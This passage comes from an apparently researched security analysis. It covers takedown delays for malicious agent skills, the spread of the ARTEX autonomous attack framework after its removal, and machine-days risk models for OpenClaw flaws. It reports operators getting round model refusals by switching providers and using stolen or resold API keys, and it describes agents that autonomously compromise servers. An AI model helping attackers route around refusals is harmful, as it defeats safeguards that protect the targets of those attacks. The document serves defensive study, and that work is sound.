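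These hours cover only the time after a report. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Marc Ohm and colleagues studied 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry and found that they had been available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. Detection has since improved because security companies now scan new packages continuously. When attackers took over 18 popular npm packages in September 2025, the malicious versions were online for only about two hours. But people downloaded those packages more than 2 billion times a week, or about 24 million in an average two-hour period. Most of those downloads would normally have been of older, safe versions, but even a small share of 24 million is a large number of downloads.

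Browser extensions are a closer parallel to skills, since they too run with the user's access to email and other accounts. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass found that extensions containing malware stayed in Google's store for 380 days on average. Google reviews extensions before publishing them, so such a review doesn't guarantee that malware is caught early.

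The classic study of takedowns concerns phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to collect passwords. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), found that ordinary phishing sites lasted a median of about 20 hours and a mean of about 62. The times roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. For such a distribution,

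mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. A ratio of 3.1 gives a σ of about 1.5, which implies that one site in ten stayed up for nearly six days or longer.

| What people could reach | Interval measured | Typical time | Longer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI projects, 2025 | Report to decision | Median under 4 hours | 8% over a day, up to about 4 days |
| Malicious packages, study from 2020 | Upload to public report | Mean 209 days | Not included here |
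| Chrome extensions with malware | Time in the store | Mean 380 days | Not included here |
| Phishing sites, 2007 | Lifetime once known | Median 20 hours, mean 62 hours | About 10% over 6 days |

ClawHub reportedly removed malicious skills two days after Koi's disclosure. That was slower than most PyPI cases in 2025, but ClawHub was new and faced hundreds of malicious skills at once. Nobody has published upload, report and removal times for a representative set of ClawHub's malicious skills, so there is no comparable median for it.

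### Downloads before removal

The harm from a delay depends on how many people download the skill in the meantime. If the rate stays constant at r downloads a day, the total after T days is

D = r × T

If the rate starts at r and doubles every d days, the total is

D = r × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Suppose a malicious skill starts with 100 downloads a day, and in the second case the rate doubles every two days, about as fast as OpenClaw's star count did in late January.

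| Removed after | Downloads at a constant rate | Downloads at a doubling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 300 | 530 |
| 5 days | 500 | 1,340 |
| 7 days | 700 | 2,980 |
| 14 days | 1,400 | 36,600 |

Removing the skill on day 5 instead of day 7 prevents 29% of the downloads if the daily number is constant, and 55% if it keeps doubling. Fast takedowns therefore help most while a tool is becoming popular, which is when its maintainers are likely to be busiest. Downloads can't keep doubling for long, so the 14-day figure is an extreme case.

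The actual ClawHavoc skills had far fewer downloads each. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu's 354 skills, or about 20 each on average. The 60 packages that Antiy found still online had 14,285 downloads, an average of 238 each. By publishing dozens of near-identical skills, the attackers could reach thousands of downloads without any one skill becoming popular.

Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated the skills' download counts to make them look popular, and security researchers downloaded copies for analysis. Many real users may also have stopped when asked to install another program. But ClawHub's counter may not include people who copied a skill directly from GitHub.

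## When the agent tool is used for attacks

People who install an attack tool know what it does and want to keep it, unlike people who install a malicious skill, who usually want to delete it once they learn what it does. The best-documented attack tool is ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX also works on systems whose owners haven't given permission.

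According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an ARTEX operator names a target and a goal. One agent splits the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out with security tools and record what they find. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from a company such as Anthropic or DeepSeek.

### From release to the first warnings

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Cisco Talos and *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) all give that month. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August, but the FBI alert it covers gives July. The mistake may have arisen because the first known attacks were in August.

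None of these sources gives the day ARTEX was released. The FBI estimates that it collected 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the repository disappeared on 8 October, the release was around 30 July. That date is a guess, so the intervals below allow for any day in July.

Poireault dates most of the public reports to October and early November. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) added advice for defenders on 30 October.

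| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| July | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX | 0 |
| August or earlier | First known attacks | At most 61 |
| Early October | The security company CrowdStrike links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions | 62 to 99 |
| 8 October | Autumn-27 publishes a statement and removes the repository | 69 to 99 |
| 30 October | Google publishes its advice | 91 to 121 |
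| 4 November | India's computer emergency team warns financial and cryptocurrency firms | 96 to 126 |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its alert | 105 to 135 |

Attackers therefore had the tool for at least a month, and perhaps more than two, before the first of these warnings. The FBI's alert came at least 74 days after the first known abuse and 36 days after the removal. By then, according to the FBI, attackers had taken personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also used a break-in at the software company ConnectWise to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

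In a statement, ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, denied any connection with the attacks and called them "entirely counter to my original intent", according to Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*. The developer promised to make ARTEX closed-source and stop updating it.

### Did use fall after the removal?

Two security companies published counts on 5 November, four weeks after the removal. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that hosted ARTEX during the research or earlier, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. Censys's *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports 1,465 hosts where anyone on the internet could reach the ARTEX console, the web page an operator uses to control the agents.

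The two counts of live consoles are close, but neither gives the number of separate users. According to Poireault, about 650 of Censys's hosts sat in two blocks of identically configured machines. One customer or reseller could be behind each block, and only about 815 hosts looked distinct. On the other hand, scans miss consoles behind firewalls. (Greig attributes the FBI's figure of "over 1,600" exposed consoles to Censys, but it matches Check Point's count better.)

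The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a later count by the security company Intezer, which searched web records over a longer period, from 1 June to 24 November. Every version of ARTEX, including the renamed forks, displays the same small icon in the browser tab. Intezer used the icon to find 8,427 internet addresses that had hosted a console, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of that period.

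Use didn't fall after the repository disappeared. New consoles went from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week afterwards. At that pace, Intezer's running total would have reached about 4,400 to 6,000 by 5 November, roughly twice Check Point's 2,557. Check Point may have stopped counting some time before it published, or its method may have missed some forks.

The figures don't show that the removal caused this rise, although The Hacker News describes it as the opposite of what the removal was supposed to achieve. By 8 October, 831 consoles had already appeared. Only a few dozen of them appeared in August, so ARTEX was already spreading quickly, at an average of about 150 new consoles a week from the start of September. The removal also came within days of the first reports about the South Korean attacks, and many people learned of the tool from those reports. ARTEX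 might have spread even faster if the original had stayed online.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day the original was removed, but it accounts for only a small part of the rise. Of the consoles whose language Intezer could determine, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. If the same shares hold for the rest, there were about 1,600 English consoles, far fewer than the 7,596 that appeared after the removal.

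These numbers count installations, and many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. Censys found that 155 of its 1,465 hosts, or 10.6%, also ran at least one other program that it classifies as a threat. The share run by criminals could be lower, because Censys's list includes tools with legitimate uses, such as a scanner by ARTEX's developer, or higher, because attackers may keep their other tools on other hosts.

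Reports of actual attacks also continued. On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents over the preceding weeks. Two days later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the tool. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) gave a second warning about ARTEX and similar programs, using "super intelligence" to mean AI. Some of the reported increase may come from investigators looking harder for ARTEX.

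### Why deletion works so poorly

The attackers behind ClawHavoc needed ClawHub to reach their victims, who would never have gone looking for malware. Once ClawHub removed a malicious skill, that skill reached few new people. Removal would do less to stop ARTEX from spreading, because people who want it will search for another copy and those who already have it can pass it on.

Suppose that k people each hold a copy, and that each copy has a probability p of disappearing, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

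1 − p^k

If each copy has a 95% chance of being removed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 43% with 11 copies and over 99% with 100. Independence is a poor assumption for forks on GitHub, because GitHub could remove many of them together, but it is more reasonable for copies on private computers in different countries.

On 20 November people forked the English translation about once every two minutes. By 24 November the translation alone had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many stars as the FBI's estimate for the original. That is about 37 forks for every 100 stars, compared with 20 to 25 for OpenClaw. People may have been making backups in case the translation disappeared too.

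The translation was still available 47 days after the original went offline. Cox spoke to several people who were distributing copies of ARTEX. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter on the same subject, took its headline from someone's refusal to take down a copy.

Other people still maintain ARTEX, so losing its original developer may not make it less useful over time. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that maintained forks have kept it available, and Poireault mentions a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. In November, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*, a report on ARTEX forks, described attackers using a tool called AntiFox to search for passwords and keys and break into accounts on Amazon's cloud service.

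Removing ARTEX in August, when only a few dozen consoles had appeared, would probably have achieved more. Nobody had publicly reported abuse by then, so the developer and GitHub had little reason to act. The month or two before the first public report was probably the best time to limit the number of copies.

Other attack tools have followed a similar course. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, withdrew CyberStrikeAI in November 2026, but forks of it remain. Many operators also had another tool available. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX, and the attackers described in the Indian warning had used both with a third tool, PentAGI. Losing one of these programs would do little to hinder such a group.

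HexStrike AI, which is older than ARTEX, was released in August 2025, and attackers soon adopted it. More than a year later, Censys found the two tools sharing infrastructure. Operators can use HexStrike AI through ordinary programming assistants such as Claude Code. Cisco Talos also describes Hephaestus, an attack tool that its operator controls entirely through the chat app Telegram. A search for web consoles can miss tools used in these ways, so ARTEX may be the most visible of these programs partly because it is easy to count.

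### What the attacks achieve

Check Point could observe ten of ARTEX's operators because they had left their databases open to the internet. According to Gibson, one operator set 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a normal reply from a website's software for a successful theft.

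Poireault reports that campaigns like these cost only a few hundred dollars, so an attacker can afford many failures. A campaign that earns nothing can still do damage. Agents in Check Point's data took control of servers and found cloud passwords, and in one case they found a way to attack a software supplier and carried out the attack on their own.

The FBI writes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Microsoft describes experienced groups using it to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords. Microsoft's names for several of these groups indicate links to China and North Korea. Their successes are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same software. Check Point's ten databases are more relevant, though operators who leave a database open are probably more careless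 than most. The databases suggest that a beginner can start a large attack but may struggle to profit from it.

Amazon describes a similar mixture in an attack with Cairn, another tool of this type. The campaign lasted 48 hours and mostly failed, but in about 11 minutes the tool found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, open-source software for marking up medical images. Developers may therefore get very little warning, though one success in a long campaign doesn't show how often such tools find new flaws. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours, which is quick for a software project but about 130 times as long as Cairn took to find the MONAI Label flaw.

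CISA listed the MONAI Label flaw with a three-day deadline, under the directive it issued in June. Such a deadline helps only if users have a repaired version to install. Without a repaired version, a hospital or agency would have to disconnect the software or stop using it.

### The case for keeping such tools public

Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX for authorised testing, and some people use it that way. A professional penetration test can be too expensive for a small company, but an agent might do a rough version for a few hundred dollars. Removing the tool may affect honest users most, because a company's security team is more likely than a criminal to respect the developer's wishes and stop using it. Open code also helps defenders study the attacks. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 copies of the software that operators had built from 11 forks.

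The weakness in this argument is that finding a flaw doesn't repair it. According to the FBI, some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. In Qualys's records, the number of machines with an urgent, known flaw took about 16 days to halve. A company gains from a public attack tool if it runs the tool before attackers do and then fixes the flaws it finds, but a company that does neither only faces more attacks.

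A developer could keep much of the benefit for defenders by offering a closed version to customers whose identity and permission to test have been checked. This works best if the code has never been public, but ARTEX's developer chose a closed version only after hundreds of people had installed the open one. The case for openness is therefore stronger for tools already in circulation than for unreleased ones.

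### Model providers, hosting companies and targets

ARTEX can't do much without a language model, so model providers could hinder an attacker by refusing harmful requests or closing the attacker's account. In Check Point's ten databases, the operators mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Three had set up American models. Check Point saw safeguards respond only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The switch didn't require a new attack tool, so the refusal didn't stop the campaign.

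Closing accounts has limits too. Greig reports that Amazon found attackers had stolen keys to AI services on a large scale and used them to pay for the search for more keys. In such cases the account belongs to another victim, and the provider can cancel the stolen key, but the attacker may already have the next one. Censys also found 43 ARTEX hosts with software for relaying or reselling access to models. A provider may see only the reseller, not the person giving the orders. An operator who runs an open model privately doesn't need a provider.

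Hosting companies can shut down the rented servers that many attackers run their consoles on. The two blocks that Censys identified contained 44% of the exposed hosts, so acting against a few customers might remove hundreds of consoles. But a hosting company can't tell from the console alone whether the operator has permission to test a system, and may need time to investigate.

That delay matters because the median console in Intezer's study stayed reachable for only eight days. The average was probably longer. When consoles appear and disappear at a steady rate, the number seen during a week is roughly

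N = a × (L + 7)

where a is the number of new consoles a day and L is their average lifetime in days. The 7 is there because the count includes consoles that were online for only part of the week. Intezer found about 162 new consoles a day after the removal and 4,200 in the final week, which gives an average lifetime of about 19 days. A hosting company that takes a week to investigate would be too late for nearly half of the consoles, but it could still shut down the 1,458 that lasted 30 days or more. Some consoles with short lives may simply have moved to a new address, so their operators would have kept working.

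Organisations under attack can't rely on lists of known addresses either. The Hacker News reports that ReversingLabs saw agents replace blocked addresses within minutes. An old address may also pass to a harmless customer, so the FBI advises organisations to check each one before they block it. Watching for unusual behaviour works better across different forks. ARTEX makes many attempts in a short time, which tends to set off alerts, but it may move on before anyone reads them.

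Cisco Talos recommends that organisations prepare to contain attacks, because people may not be able to assess and stop one in time. A security team that reads its alerts once a day could easily miss a three-hour break-in. Automatically isolating suspicious accounts would help, though it will sometimes lock out legitimate users.

The FBI notes that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as old services and websites for suppliers. Owners can repair these systems or take them offline without knowing which fork an attacker will use.

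## Calculating how many machines are at risk, and for how long

A machine-day of risk is one vulnerable machine for one day. A flaw that leaves 1,000 machines open to attack for ten days creates 10,000 machine-days of risk, the same as one that leaves 10,000 machines open for a single day. Using this unit, one can combine the speeds of adoption, fixing and patching in one calculation and work out how much risk a faster response at each stage would remove.

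### The basic formula

Suppose that a flaw has been in a tool since its first version, so every copy is vulnerable until the developers release a fix on day T. Until then the number of copies grows at a constant rate g:

N(t) = N(T) × e^(−g(T − t))

The machine-days before the fix are the area under this curve, which is N(T) ÷ g. For a given N(T), fast growth makes this area small because most of the machines were added shortly before the fix.

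If every copy installed after the fix is safe and users repair a constant fraction m of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, the number still vulnerable s days after the fix is N(T) × e^(−ms). The area under that curve is N(T) ÷ m.

Doubling times and half-lives are easier to picture than rates. If the number of copies doubles every d days, g is ln 2 ÷ d, and if the half-life is h days, m is ln 2 ÷ h. The total is then

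machine-days = N(T) × (d + h) ÷ ln 2

and the share that comes after the fix is h ÷ (d + h). That share doesn't depend on the number of machines.

### OpenClaw at the end of January

This example starts with the 21,639 exposed instances that Censys found on 31 January 2026, and assumes that all of them were vulnerable and that the fix came out that day. The doubling time of 1.58 days comes from the growth in Censys's count over the previous week. The half-life of 30 days is a guess, longer than the 16 days in Qualys's records for companies because most people who run OpenClaw have no IT department to update it.

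| Period | Calculation | Machine-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 21,639 ÷ 0.439 | 49,000 | 5% |
| After the fix | 21,639 ÷ 0.0231 | 937,000 | 95% |

Almost all of the risk comes after a fix exists. The number of vulnerable machines rises from 1,000 to 21,639 in one week, then takes another 133 days to fall back to 1,000. The incident window, defined here as the time when more than 1,000 machines are vulnerable, lasts about 140 days.

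The doubling time of 1.58 days used here looks sound. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw two exposed OpenClaw control panels on 11 January, six days after the first release that included a control panel. Growth from two to 21,639 in 20 days means a doubling time of 1.5 days.

If growth had continued at that pace, delaying the fix by a week would have left 21.6 times as many machines vulnerable when it arrived, or about 467,000, and the total would have been 21 million machine-days. But growth slowed. Censys counted 85,478 panels on 7 April, which gives a doubling time of 33 days from the end of January, so a week's delay would have done much less harm than the formula implies.

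OpenClaw's maintainers released the fix for the one-click flaw on 29 January, two days earlier than the example assumes. At the same growth rate, about 9,000 copies would have been exposed on that date, which reduces the total from 986,000 machine-days to 410,000.

### New copies of the old version

Assuming that every new copy is safe underestimates the number of machines at risk. A hosting company may offer a ready-made server image that still contains the old version, and a fork may not have adopted the fix. Someone whose npm settings reject very recent releases could also install the flawed version after the fix is out.

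Let p be the share of new installations that are vulnerable. If the total number of copies N keeps growing at rate g, the vulnerable number V changes at the rate

dV/dt = p × g × N − m × V

At the moment of the fix, V equals N, so the number of vulnerable machines keeps rising if p is greater than m ÷ g, which equals d ÷ h. In the example, this threshold is 1.58 ÷ 30, or 5.3%, so the number keeps rising after the fix if more than about one in 19 new installations uses the old version.

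A smaller p can also leave many copies vulnerable if the rush continues, because the number of new copies grows every day. After another week of growth at the January rate, there would be 467,000 copies in total, and the number of vulnerable ones would be as follows.

| Share of new copies with the old version | Vulnerable machines a week after the fix |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18,400 |
| 1% | 22,700 |
| 5% | 39,700 |
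| 10% | 61,000 |

In the last row, only 13% of all copies are vulnerable, but the number of possible victims has almost tripled. A scanning company that reported only percentages would describe this as a great improvement.

The problem disappears once growth slows. From February to August, OpenClaw's stars had an average doubling time of 195 days. At that rate, the threshold is 650%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the number of vulnerable machines has to fall from the first day.

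Nobody has measured p for OpenClaw. The best clue comes from SecurityScorecard. Its researcher Jeremy Turner said that exposure to a flaw usually declines after the first scan, but OpenClaw's kept increasing. The company flagged 35.4% of the copies it had observed as vulnerable. If that share applied to its widely reported total of 135,000, about 48,000 machines would be vulnerable, nearly four times the 12,812 it had first found open to takeover. An increase of that size would require many new installations of the old version. However, the total may be cumulative, in which case the increase is weak evidence about p.

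### Users who wait, and users who never update

A single half-life underestimates the risk, because the slowest users contribute most of the machine-days. If several groups of users update at different speeds, h in the formula becomes the average of their half-lives, weighted by the size of each group. In the two-group curve that matched Qualys's data, 82% of the vulnerable machines had a half-life of 11 days and 18% had one of 240 days. The weighted average is 51 days, so 21,639 machines would add up to 1.6 million machine-days after the fix. The slower 18% of machines account for 82% of those machine-days. A single half-life of 16 days would give 500,000.

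Some owners may never update at all. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 web servers after the OpenSSL project announced a serious flaw in its encryption software on 30 July 2002. Many studies rely on version numbers, but Rescorla sent each server a harmless malformed message to see whether the flaw was still there. Over the first four weeks the percentage of vulnerable servers followed the curve

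V(t) = 36 × e^(−0.11t) + 60

The first part shrinks quickly, with a half-life of a little over six days. The second part stays constant, because about 60% of the servers showed no sign of ever being fixed. On 13 September, a worm called Slapper, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, began to exploit the flaw. Patching started again and levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable.

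Rescorla concludes that there were three groups of roughly equal size: people who patch when they hear of a flaw, people who patch when attacks begin, and people who do neither. The evidence for the middle group is fairly good. The worm was announced through the same channels as the flaw, so ignorance of the flaw is unlikely to explain all of the late patching. But the proportions may differ for other flaws, since the evidence comes from only one.

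If the vulnerable share levels off at a floor above zero, machine-days keep accumulating indefinitely, so the total has to be calculated over a fixed period. If OpenClaw's 21,639 machines followed Rescorla's first curve for a year, they would accumulate 4.8 million machine-days. If a worm appeared on day 45 and led administrators to cut the vulnerable share to a third within a few weeks, the total would be about 3 million. Both totals are several times the 937,000 in the example, even though the first administrators to respond in Rescorla's study acted faster than the example's 30-day half-life assumes.

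Recent scans show the same dependence on news for Cleo, a product for transferring files. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports Censys data showing that 1.9% of Cleo servers moved to a newer version in a typical month, which corresponds to a half-life of three years. After the disclosure of a critical flaw in late 2024, the monthly rate jumped to 38.4%, a half-life of about six weeks. By contrast, owners of Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, upgraded 5% to 9% of their servers a month whether or not there was news of a flaw, according to Pogorelec. The formula treats m as constant, which suits Jenkins much better than Cleo.

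The closest comparison for OpenClaw is probably n8n, a self-hosted program that connects AI agents to other services. The median n8n server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version. If users update at a constant rate, the median time since their last update equals the half-life, which would be about four months here. At that rate, 71% of servers would still be vulnerable to a flaw two months after it was fixed. Censys found in its July data that 76% of n8n servers with a readable version had at least one critical flaw from the period up to May, so a four-month half-life is plausible. If OpenClaw's users update at the same rate, the example's total after the fix rises from 937,000 machine-days to 3.7 million.

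How quickly a server gets fixed also depends on who manages it. Four weeks after the OpenSSL announcement, 71% of the servers Rescorla studied in the smallest groups were still vulnerable, but only 15% of the 69 run by the hosting company Verio were. Another hosting company fixed none of its servers until the worm appeared, then fixed them all. In March, about half of OpenClaw's exposed copies ran on the servers of three large Chinese companies. This gives only limited reason to expect quick fixes, because customers who rent a bare server normally have to update their own software.

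### From machine-days to successful attacks

Let a be the chance that attackers take over a given vulnerable machine on a given day. If a is small, the expected number of victims is simply a multiplied by the machine-days. For larger values this overstates the harm, because a machine counts as a victim only once. After the fix, each machine faces a race between its owner and the attackers, and the chance that the attackers win is

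a ÷ (a + m)

The next table applies both methods to the example, assuming that attacks go on at a steady rate from the tool's first day.

| Chance of takeover per machine-day | Simple multiplication | Counting each machine once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 950 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 98,600 | 18,300 |

There is little evidence on which row is realistic. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company Pillar Security set up a decoy OpenClaw Gateway and saw attempts to exploit it within minutes or hours. The attackers knew how the Gateway's protocol worked, so they weren't simply trying common weaknesses at random. But attempts can fail, and Censys found that most exposed copies still asked for a token. If a machine faced four attempts a day, each with a 1 in 400 chance of success, the value of a would be about 1 in 100.

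The date of the first attack and the attacker's method also matter. A single prepared attacker can try every reachable machine within hours, since Cruz's scan of OpenClaw's usual port took no longer than that. In that case, the number of victims depends on how many machines are vulnerable that day, not on the machine-days before or after it.

| Attack begins | Steady attacks, 1 in 100 a day | One sweep of all machines | One sweep, tool doubling every 195 days |
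|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the fix | 6,900 | 1,000 | 21,100 |
| Day of the fix | 6,500 | 21,600 | 21,600 |
| 5 days after | 5,800 | 19,300 | 19,300 |
| 30 days after | 3,300 | 10,800 | 10,800 |

The sweeps assume that every attempt on a vulnerable machine succeeds, so they are upper limits.

In the fast-growing case, attacking before the fix adds little damage. A sweep a week before the fix finds only 1,000 machines, and starting steady attacks a week early adds about 5% to the number of victims. An attacker who already knows of the flaw may gain by waiting for the tool to become popular. For a slow-growing tool, nearly all the machines are already there a week before the fix, so a secret early attack is as bad as a late one.

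Patching at ordinary speed is a poor defence against a sweep. In Rapid7's data for 2025, the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the KEV catalogue was five days. With a half-life of 30 days, 89% of the machines would still be vulnerable five days after the fix. Even with the four-day half-life that Chrome's silent updates achieved in 2009, 42% would still be vulnerable.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

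A worm needs even less time than most attackers, because each machine it infects starts looking for more. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how fast defenders would have to react to one. They used a standard formula for epidemics, in which i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

For a worm that tries random internet addresses, β is r × N ÷ 2^32. Here r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses in IPv4, the older and still common addressing system.

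The main case was Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001. An infected machine trying ten addresses a second would find a new victim about every 20 minutes. In the simulations, blocking the addresses of infected machines contained the worm only if defenders reacted to each infection in less than 20 minutes, because a slower reaction lets the average infected machine infect another before it is blocked. Defenders had two hours if they instead filtered out messages containing the worm's code, because one description of the code is enough to stop every copy. Against a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, filtering had to start within two minutes.

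These limits assume that the whole internet helps with the defence. When only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, a worm making 100 tries a second still reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the networks reacted. Moore and colleagues did not treat patching as a way to stop an outbreak, because most owners had taken 16 days to fix the flaw that Code-Red used.

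The same formula also gives estimates for OpenClaw. With 21,639 vulnerable machines and ten random tries a second, each infected machine would take about five and a half hours to find another, and the worm would take about 55 hours to spread from one machine to half of them. If users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, they would have patched about 5% by then. With 85,478 vulnerable machines, the worm would need only 16 hours, because random tries would find a vulnerable machine more often. Wider adoption therefore gives a worm more victims and leaves less time to protect them. A worm that started with a list of OpenClaw addresses would spread even faster.

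This danger applies only to flaws that an attacker can exploit without any help from the user, unlike the one-click flaw.

### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the original example and keeps the others.

| Change | Machine-days | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 986,000 | |
| Fix comes one day earlier | 636,000 | −36% |
| Fix comes one week later, with growth continuing | 21.3 million | +2,060% |
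| Half-life of 4 days | 174,000 | −82% |
| Half-life of 16 days | 549,000 | −44% |
| Half-life of 120 days | 3.8 million | +285% |
| Doubling time of 2.5 days, same number at the fix | 1.01 million | +3% |
| Only 32% of the machines vulnerable | 315,000 | −68% |

During a rush like January's, the date of the fix matters most. Each extra day of delay adds N(T) × (1 + h ÷ d) machine-days, or about 20 for every machine that exists at the time. Shortening the half-life by a day removes only 1.44 per machine. The exact doubling time has little effect once the number of machines is known, but predicting that number depends heavily on it.

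Once growth slows enough, cutting a day from the half-life starts to remove more machine-days than cutting a day from the time to fix. With a half-life of 30 days, this happens when the doubling time exceeds about 68 days. If growth in stars reflects growth in installations, OpenClaw passed that point in the spring. Its maintainers already fix prominent flaws in one to three days, so faster fixes would help little, whereas automatic updates could remove most of the machine-days.

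The finding that 95% of the risk follows the fix also depends on very fast growth. Exposed copies of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different language models, increased by 97% in nine months, according to Censys, even as attackers were exploiting one of its flaws. At that rate, the number doubles about every 280 days. With a half-life of 30 days, only 10% of the machine-days for a flaw present from the beginning would come after the fix. The other 90% were dangerous only if somebody knew about the flaw, so the risk for slow-growing software depends heavily on when attackers first discover it. LiteLLM's growth is closer to the norm than OpenClaw's, since Censys found that all the exposed AI software it tracks grew by 63% over the same nine months.

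The number of vulnerable machines is the least certain input. SecurityScorecard's February scan found 32% of copies open to takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the share with any vulnerability at 63%. *ASTELD* gives more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances out of its doubtful total of 500,000, or 3%. Multiplying one company's total by another's percentage could therefore give widely different answers. A direct count of machines with the flaw in question is a safer starting point.

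### What the formula leaves out

A copy of OpenClaw that keeps a shopping list is worth much less to a thief than one that holds a company's passwords. If a few machines held half of the total value and their owners patched with a half-life of four days, while everyone else's half-life was 30 days, the average half-life, weighted by value, would be 17 days. Counting every machine equally would then overstate the risk. It would understate the risk if the most valuable copies belonged to people who avoid updates because they can't tolerate an interruption.

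The example also leaves out copies that scans can't reach. Leaving them out is roughly correct for a flaw that requires a direct connection, but it makes 21,639 too low for the one-click flaw, perhaps by a large factor.

Owners also switch off copies they no longer want. If they do so at a rate w, the machine-days after the fix fall to N(T) ÷ (m + w). The number of exposed OpenClaw copies seems to have fallen since the spring. Hinton reports that n8n had 113,926 servers, more than twice as many as OpenClaw. That puts OpenClaw below 57,000, compared with 85,478 in April. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios article, gives just over 54,000. If the April count and ClawBeat's used the same method, the number was halving about every 150 days, although some owners may have moved their copies behind a firewall instead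 of deleting them.

Switching off at that rate would reduce the example's machine-days after the fix by 17%, to 780,000. The reduction would be 44% if users patched as slowly as n8n's seem to. Both figures assume that owners remove vulnerable copies as readily as safe ones. In Censys's study of four older products, the oldest versions kept almost the same share for more than two years, probably because nobody was looking after those servers. Such servers can still matter. Rescorla's leftover machines included some at universities and government agencies, and Slapper used the machines it infected to attack others.

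The largest omission is that OpenClaw has many flaws at once. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 up to 15 May. Adding up the machine-days for each flaw would count the same machines repeatedly, because one update usually fixes every flaw found so far.

A better question is how often a typical machine has at least one serious flaw that its owner has not yet repaired. If fixes for serious flaws come out at random at an average rate of λ a day, and users update at rate m, the long-run share of machines with such a flaw is

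λ ÷ (λ + m)

With one serious flaw a month and a half-life of 30 days, 59% of machines are vulnerable to something at any moment. With one a week, the share is 86%. Shortening the half-life to four days would cut these shares to 16% and 45%. The formula leaves out the time developers take to write each fix, because it counts only flaws that already have a fix.

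## Forecasting when incidents will happen

The machine-days model starts when somebody finds a flaw in a tool. Planners need an earlier estimate of how likely attackers are to target a particular tool by a particular date.

### A question that can be settled

People could disagree about whether a forecast of "confirmed exploitation of tool X within 30 days of its passing 100,000 stars" came true. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw covers four cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026, all carried out by researchers. Criminals were uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in the same days, but nobody knows how many users those skills infected. If the question required a proven victim, the answer might be "no" even for OpenClaw.

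A more workable version would be:

> In the 30 days after tool X first reaches 100,000 GitHub stars, will anyone other than a researcher or authorised tester attack its users through a flaw in the tool or a malicious add-on in its official registry? Failed attacks count if they could have worked on an ordinary installation. The judge decides on day 90, using dated evidence.

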